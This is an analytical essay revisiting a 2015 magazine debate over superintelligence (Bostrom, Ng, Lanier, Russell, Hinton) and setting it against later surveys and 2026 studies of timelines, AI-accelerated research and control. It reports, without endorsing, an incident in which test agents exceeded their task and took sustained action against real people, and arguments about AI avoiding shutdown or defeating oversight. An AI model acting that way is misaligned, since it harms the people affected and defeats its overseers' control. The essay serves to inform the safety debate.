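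He had a technical reason for thinking human-level AI was far off. In machine translation, a field Baidu worked in, systems that translated between English and Chinese had been trained on nearly all the parallel text in the world, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, and they still translated much worse than people. He argued that human brains must therefore learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. This was a fair inference about the systems he knew, but it didn't show how long the new algorithms would take to find.

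Ng's claim that there was nothing to work on is weaker, because Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had just published a list of problems that researchers could start on. Ng also said repeatedly that software was becoming more intelligent without becoming sentient. This misses Bostrom's argument, since a machine can pursue a goal without feeling anything. Russell later answered the comparison with Mars in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an extract from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He pointed out that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies are spending huge sums on making AI more capable. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

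Ng did not change his mind. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that in March 2016 he repeated the comparison and said he had no objection to committees on the subject but did not want to be on one. He had already served on one in 2009. He used the comparison again a year later (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017), and in 2023 he publicly opposed the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause.

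### Lanier and religion

Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft researcher and technology critic, told Khatchadourian that even calling the disagreement a debate was a mistake. People think it is about technology, he said, "but it is really about religion". He had made a fuller case a year earlier in a talk for the website Edge, though on its own the remark sounds like a way to avoid arguing.

Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, objects to the story people tell about AI, in which machines cross a threshold, gain supreme power and rule over humanity. He doesn't object to the algorithms, some of which he had worked on. He thinks that technical people who rejected traditional religion have recreated its superstitions, including an end of days. He also thinks the story does economic harm. Translation software depends on fresh examples from millions of human translators every day, but because companies present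 it as a freestanding intelligence, nobody thinks of paying them. He compares this to telling labourers that their pyramid is for a god when it serves an elite.

He imagines someone inventing a cheap assassination drone that anyone can print. It makes no difference, he says, whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI sends the drones out. He argues that society should control the drones, because they do the killing, and that talk of dangerous algorithms is a way to avoid that difficult political job.

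Lanier's drone example works for an AI about as capable as a gang of teenagers. Bostrom was worried about one that could invent new weapons, or persuade people to build them, faster than anyone could ban the old ones. The religious comparison partly fits transhumanists. Bostrom wore an ankle band engraved with contact information for Alcor, the cryonics facility that is to freeze his body when he dies, and he told Khatchadourian that many traditions see "merging with something greater" as a form of heaven. But people can reach a true belief for religious reasons, so the comparison doesn't settle whether a superintelligent machine would be dangerous. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) complained that some contributors to the discussion of Lanier's talk had probably not had time to read *Superintelligence*.

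Lanier's best argument is that researchers who say progress is accelerating cannot conclude that they will reach their goal soon, because they do not know how far they have to go. Feigenbaum's prediction that it will take "eons" is weak for the same reason.

Lanier repeated the argument about religion in a New York debate, which Baer (2016) describes in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't Just Technology — It's Also a Religion*. One of his opponents, Martine Rothblatt, had founded a transhumanist religion, Terasem. In a 2023 New Yorker essay, "There Is No A.I.", Lanier still urged people to think of AI as a tool rather than a creature, and to credit and pay those whose data it uses.

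### Rutherford's moonshine

Russell replied to Lanier on Edge in November 2014 with a story from nuclear physics, which he later also told Khatchadourian. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on radioactivity, said that anyone who expected to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read this in the newspaper the next day and was irritated. He went for a walk in London and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which an atom struck by a neutron releases more neutrons, which strike other atoms. Rutherford threw Szilard out when he came to discuss the idea, according to Khatchadourian. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945.

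The story shows that a great expert can be wrong about what is possible in his own field, and that the idea that proves him wrong can come within a day. It is a good reply to anyone who thinks Feigenbaum's confidence settles the matter, but a much weaker reason to think that AI was close. Russell picked a case in which the sceptical expert turned out to be wrong, while the best-known mistaken predictions in AI had mostly been too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had said in 1957 that machines would match human intelligence "in a visible future". Szilard's breakthrough also took years to complete. He did not know at first which element would sustain a chain reaction, and he did not see uranium release the neutrons he needed until March 1939. Physicists in 1933 also knew from measurements that the energy was in the atom. The human brain similarly shows that human-level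 intelligence is possible, but nobody had comparable evidence for an intelligence explosion.

Russell conceded in the same comment that his story did not prove AI would end the world. He thought a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility" was enough, and he offered one that did not depend on physics. People build AI systems to make decisions that score well on some objective, which may not match human values because those are very hard to specify. A capable system will also pursue instrumental goals, such as avoiding shutdown. And if the system controls n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the other n − k to extremes. For example, a system that runs a factory and whose objective counts only cost will dump waste in the river if that saves a penny, because river water is not one of its k variables. This argument doesn't assume that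 the machine is conscious or chooses its own goals, so it is a better reply to Etzioni and Ng than Russell's story is.

Etzioni and Russell also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. "Show me the evidence," Etzioni told Khatchadourian. Russell said that Bostrom had described problems that might arise, and that no one had proved "why those are not real". Etzioni's demand is normal in science, where people who make a claim have to support it, while Russell's is normal in engineering, where the builder has to show that the bridge will stand up. Russell's standard seems more suitable because billions of dollars are going into building AI, although it does not determine how much anyone should spend on safety.

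Russell has since changed his mind about the remedy. In 2014 he called regulation of basic AI research infeasible and misdirected, and wanted the field to change its own goals instead. In 2023 he signed the call for a six-month pause, and in 2025 he and Hinton signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

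### Jobs, privacy and weapons

Most of the researchers who were taking up ethical questions in 2015 were more interested in privacy, unemployment, weapons and driverless cars. They could point to people whom AI might soon affect and to decisions that governments could already take. Ng told Garling (2015), in *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*, that self-driving cars might affect the jobs of 3.5 million American truck drivers, and that hype about "evil killer robots" was an "unnecessary distraction" from this. By 2017 he was saying that the hype served to whitewash job losses. In Irish Tech News' *The Singularity Is Not Coming Soon, and Other AI Insights*, Etzioni named jobs, privacy and weapons as risks, and wanted policy to be based on rationally weighing costs and benefits. In December 2015 the organisers of *Algorithms Among Us* (2015), a symposium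 at a major machine learning conference, added legal liability to the list. They also wanted researchers to join the public debate so that their field would not become its victim, as they thought genetic engineering had.

Bostrom told Khatchadourian he was afraid that this trend would "swallow up" long-term concerns, though he added that it might be useful to build bridges. He had some grounds for the fear. In the foreword to the Royal Society's conference report, the organisers mention the "heated public debate" about AI and then turn to its economic benefits and medical uses. Their summary includes the question of how to avoid existential threats from a superintelligence, but only after questions about personal data, jobs and collaboration between people and machines.

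Bostrom and Ng each feared the other's subject would use up the available attention. In 2015 at least, attention to both was growing. Musk's grants paid for work on jobs and weapons as well as superintelligence, and the Future of Life Institute's *NIPS Symposium 2015* (2015) page for *Algorithms Among Us* lists Bostrom as a participant. Some of the research also applied to both subjects. Russell thought even fairly unintelligent machines would need to be aligned with human values to work around people. But an economist who studies truck drivers learns little about how to control a superintelligence, so such research could crowd out what Bostrom wanted if funders had to choose.

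### In the hall at the Royal Society

The man who objected to Bostrom's talk in London still thought AI could do harm. "We can't control basic computer worms," he said, and he expected the AI of the future to be adaptive and spread across many machines. People would work with it, or for it, but would not necessarily contain it. Worms are a good example because they are far simpler than any AI and still escape their creators' control. Bostrom, frustrated, replied that some people find the problem hopeless and others think it will solve itself. His reply was about the effect of such views and did not address the point about worms.

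It also left out the sceptics whom Khatchadourian quotes most. Etzioni, Ng and Feigenbaum said that it was too early to work on the problem, not that it was hopeless or would solve itself. Their view is also a reason for doing nothing now, but it needs a different answer, about how long the control problem would take to solve and whether anyone could usefully start.

Hassabis was even harder to classify. He told the audience that DeepMind was an "Apollo Program" with two steps, to "solve intelligence" and then "use it to solve everything else". He meant problems such as disease and climate change, which he thought might be too complex for even the best human scientists. His system had beaten professional players at many Atari games but still failed at tasks that needed long-range planning or knowledge of the world. DeepMind wanted it to form abstract concepts and apply what it learned in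 one game to another, and planned to try it on Go. When Google bought DeepMind, reportedly for half a billion dollars, the founders required as a precaution that nobody use their work for espionage or defence and that an ethics board oversee it as they came closer to real AI.

Such conditions last only as long as the owner is willing to keep them. Google never published the ethics board's membership. In February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the announcement of Google's new AI principles, which dropped the company's 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons. In 2023 he had signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and in 2025 he thought human-level AI was probably five to ten years away.

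Hinton, the keynote speaker, said in his talk that computers were still "a few orders of magnitude" short of the resources needed for human-level understanding. He told Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and counted himself among the hopeless. He worried that "political systems will use it to terrorize people", and he believed that agencies such as the NSA were already trying to abuse similar technology. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Khatchadourian is reminded of Robert Oppenheimer, who said of the atomic bomb that scientists go ahead with something "technically sweet" and argue about what to do with it afterwards.

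Khatchadourian later asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton said that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He allowed that a baby can control its mother, but only because of "biological hardwiring". His answer is very close to Bostrom's argument about gorillas, although the date he gave makes him easy to mistake for one of the article's sceptics.

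Hinton later changed his mind about the date. He left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were thirty to fifty years away or more, but no longer did. The newspaper added that he had stopped quoting Oppenheimer when people asked why he worked on something dangerous. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he used the example of the baby and its mother again, this time to propose that developers try to give AI something like maternal instincts, since this was the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

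## What they disagreed about, and the evidence since

The people in the article disagreed about three questions on which there is now more evidence: how soon human-level AI would arrive, whether AI could speed up its own improvement, and whether people could control it. A researcher's answer to one question did not determine their answers to the others. Hinton, for example, did not expect human-level AI before 2070 but still doubted that people would stay in control.

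### How soon?

Khatchadourian reports that the median response to a recent poll by Bostrom gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050. Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe the poll in full in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and asked by what year it would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of existing. They approached 549 people in four groups and received 170 replies.

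| Group | Replies | Median year for even odds | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, Thessaloniki | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence, Oxford | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
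| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

The overall median was 2040. Khatchadourian's 2050 is the figure for the most-cited authors, and he does not say that only 29 of them replied. It is still the better figure to quote, because 72 of the 170 overall replies came from people at the Oxford conferences, who were committed to building general AI. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, a review written a month before the article, Muehlhauser (2015) found that the most-cited group was the only one in any survey until then to avoid selection problems.

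Even that group had weaknesses, since people who think the question is confused are less likely to answer it. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. Those answers gave no sign that the majority who had not replied expected later dates, but three are too few to rule it out. Müller and Bostrom also conceded that they should have explained what "most" professions meant.

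Khatchadourian presents the poll as a sign that attitudes had shifted with deep learning, but it ran from November 2012 to May 2013, before DeepMind's Atari results. An older survey that Müller and Bostrom reprint is better evidence of a shift. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth project, 100 of 123 participants said that machines able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence were more than fifty years away or would never come. The question and the participants differed from the later poll's, so the comparison is rough.

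The article also mentions a survey at the Puerto Rico conference without giving its result. The Future of Life Institute wrote, in a text that Futurism republished, that most AI researchers there guessed human-level AI would come before 2060, while some experts still thought it was centuries away. Elsewhere the institute has put the median guess at 2045. Richard Sutton told Khatchadourian there was a 25 per cent chance of it by 2030 and a 10 per cent chance that it would never happen. His estimate allowed that either camp could be right, and few others quoted in the article were as explicit about their uncertainty.

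Tomaso Poggio of MIT was more definite. In October 2014 he said that describing the content of an image would be one of the hardest intellectual tasks for a machine and would take another cycle of basic research lasting at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a network that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio told Khatchadourian that the network merely associated objects with words and did not understand what it saw. He then conceded that human intelligence might be the same thing, and asked, "How do you decide?" That is a fair question about understanding, but his forecast was about describing images, which AI systems now do routinely, with almost eight of his twenty years left.

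Tom Mitchell explained why it was so hard to predict when AI would arrive. If the brain is a million tricks that evolution found one by one, such as those for smell, faces and animals, then AI was very far off. If intelligence comes from some twenty-three general mechanisms working together, AI might be much closer. Computer vision had not needed a million tricks, and Mitchell no longer felt that there were "gaping holes". Large language models have since strengthened the case for the second possibility, because broadly the same training methods produce systems that translate, write software and describe pictures. This does not show that researchers have found all the mechanisms intelligence needs.

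Etzioni distrusted Bostrom's poll and ran his own in 2016. He asked fellows of AAAI when people would achieve superintelligence, and 80 replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5 per cent chose ten to twenty-five years, 67.5 per cent chose more than twenty-five, and 25 per cent chose never. He concluded in MIT Technology Review that the experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that a distant risk can still be serious. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years". Etzioni's results also fit Bostrom's quite well, since the most-cited authors Bostrom polled had given even odds of human-level AI by 2050 and expected superintelligence to take longer.

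Surveys of AI researchers since then have used a stricter definition. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer to the question closest to Müller and Bostrom's was 2057, but the dates varied by decades depending on the wording. Researchers asked about "every task" gave even odds that machines would reach this level within 40 years, while those asked about a series of occupations and then all occupations gave even odds within 90 years. They gave 50 years for the job of AI researcher, ten years longer than the estimate for every task, although AI research is one of those tasks.

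*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the same gap in the largest survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues conducted in October 2023 and published two years later. The 2,778 participants gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. They gave even odds that all occupations would be fully automated by 2116. The difference is surprising because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and Grace and colleagues could not explain it.

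Muehlhauser had suspected that people with no real idea when a technology will arrive tend to place it ten to fifty years ahead, and postpone the date as time passes. The surveys of 2013, 2016 and 2022 fit this fairly well, since the date for even odds was always about forty years away. In 2023 it was only 24 years away, so researchers were by then responding to events. But they had not simply been too cautious before, because later participants put 15 of the 18 specific milestones in the 2016 survey further off than the 2016 participants had.

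Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a panel surveyed in April and May 2026. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that beats nine in ten professionals at nearly all the useful non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. A footnote gives a different standard, "top human performance". The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If they do agree by then, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. Without that assumption, the experts' date for even odds is about 2057.

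AI came close to one of these experts' forecasts before the survey had even closed. They expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On May 8, the evaluation group METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", expects much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At roughly that point, a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up AI, even if it could have the best human team in the world. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

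Their record is a reason for some caution. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) hardly changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The sharp revision three months later followed a single new estimate of how fast AI research was moving at Anthropic, so the forecast depends heavily on that estimate.

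| Forecast | What has to happen | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors, 2013 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2057 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | Nearly all non-physical professional work | 2050, if before 2100 |
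| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | AI research without human researchers | 2027 |

The dates refer to different events. A system that could replace every researcher at an AI company but could not wire a house would meet the last definition in the table, but not those that cover every task or occupation. Etzioni's statement to Khatchadourian that nobody responsible expected "anything remotely like A.I." within five to ten years is also ambiguous. By 2025 AI could converse and write programs but could not do most jobs, so whether he was right depends on what "remotely" covers.

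A test fixed in advance would help, and Muehlhauser sketched one in 2015. The machine must match the median worker in 95 per cent of the occupations on the US government's list, after at most six months' training and at no more than 10,000 times the cost. The 2027 forecast will be the first to reach its date, but outsiders may struggle to check what a company would choose to do without its staff. Feigenbaum's prediction of "eons" is even harder to test, since only the arrival of human-level AI could prove it wrong.

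### Can AI speed up its own improvement?

In 2015 Khatchadourian wrote that no programmer had ever created code that could substantially improve itself. He added that nobody knew whether machine intelligence had an upper limit, or whether better software would be enough without slow learning from experience. Researchers were divided in surveys from 2016, 2022 and 2023, in which the median participant saw about an even chance that, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years.

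AI models now write code and help with experiments that researchers use to build the next model. This is closer to Good's machines that design better machines than to the self-rewriting program Khatchadourian described, although people still direct the work.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of the effect. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its systems twice as quickly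 as a year earlier, which is broader than what METR measured.

The estimate comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that the company tuned its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors did.

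Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up. They tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the total speed-up was 1.9 times, as estimated, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Readers cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

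So Khatchadourian's sentence no longer describes the state of the field. But an intelligence explosion requires more than faster research. Suppose that successive generations of AI multiply the original speed of research by 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75. Each generation adds less than the one before, and research never exceeds four times its original speed. If the multiples are instead 2, 4, 8 and 16, research is more than ten times as fast by the fourth generation. METR found about a doubling, which is consistent with either sequence because both start with one.

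The difference depends on whether AI gets better at finding improvements faster than they get harder to find, and whether the supply of computing power for experiments keeps up. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and human staff to slow, which would hold back progress before counting any help from AI. But METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Repeated measurements would show which sequence is closer to the truth, especially if they covered several companies and messy work without clear answers. A multiple that kept rising would be strong evidence for Good's loop, while one that stayed near two would count against it.

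### Can people control it?

In 2015 the debate rested almost entirely on argument rather than evidence. Herbert Simon had agreed that people must keep a computer's goals in line with their own, but added, "I am not convinced that this will be difficult." Researchers had long been split. In a 1972 poll cited by Müller and Bostrom, about half of respondents thought the risk of machines taking over human affairs was negligible, and most of the rest thought it was substantial.

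Later surveys show that the worry extended beyond Bostrom's circle. The median researcher in the 2016 survey gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly. In 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. These figures measure concern, but they are weak evidence about the danger itself because nobody has a track record of forecasting anything similar.

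The behaviour of real systems now provides some evidence. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an incident during one of the institute's tests of hacking ability. AI agents with internet access went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. This happened in a small number of runs, and it was one of several cases that year in which agents under test did things their operators had not intended. The institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and began to monitor runs as they happened.

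The agents' behaviour supports one part of Bostrom's argument, that a capable system may pursue a task in ways nobody intended. It also shows that the same system can now have both intelligence and autonomy, which Etzioni treated as separate in 2014.

The incident is much weaker evidence for the rest of Bostrom's argument. The agents went too far in pursuing a task people had given them, in a test that deliberately gave them an attacker's tools. That doesn't show that they wanted to gather resources or avoid shutdown to serve a goal of their own. People also discovered what the agents had done and tightened the controls. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models were low in July 2026, though METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

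The successful clean-up also does not show that people could control a superintelligence. It worked because the staff could understand what the agents had done and cut off their access, and Bostrom worries about a machine clever enough to prevent both. Researchers can get partial evidence from weaker systems by testing whether people, or less capable models that they trust, reliably catch misbehaviour by more capable ones, and whether failures become rarer as the gap in capability widens. If oversight kept getting worse as models improved, Hinton's doubts would look well founded. But good results would not establish that oversight would work on a system far more capable than those tested.

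Bostrom's case for starting early also depends on how long the control problem would take to solve. He and Müller did not ask their experts about that.
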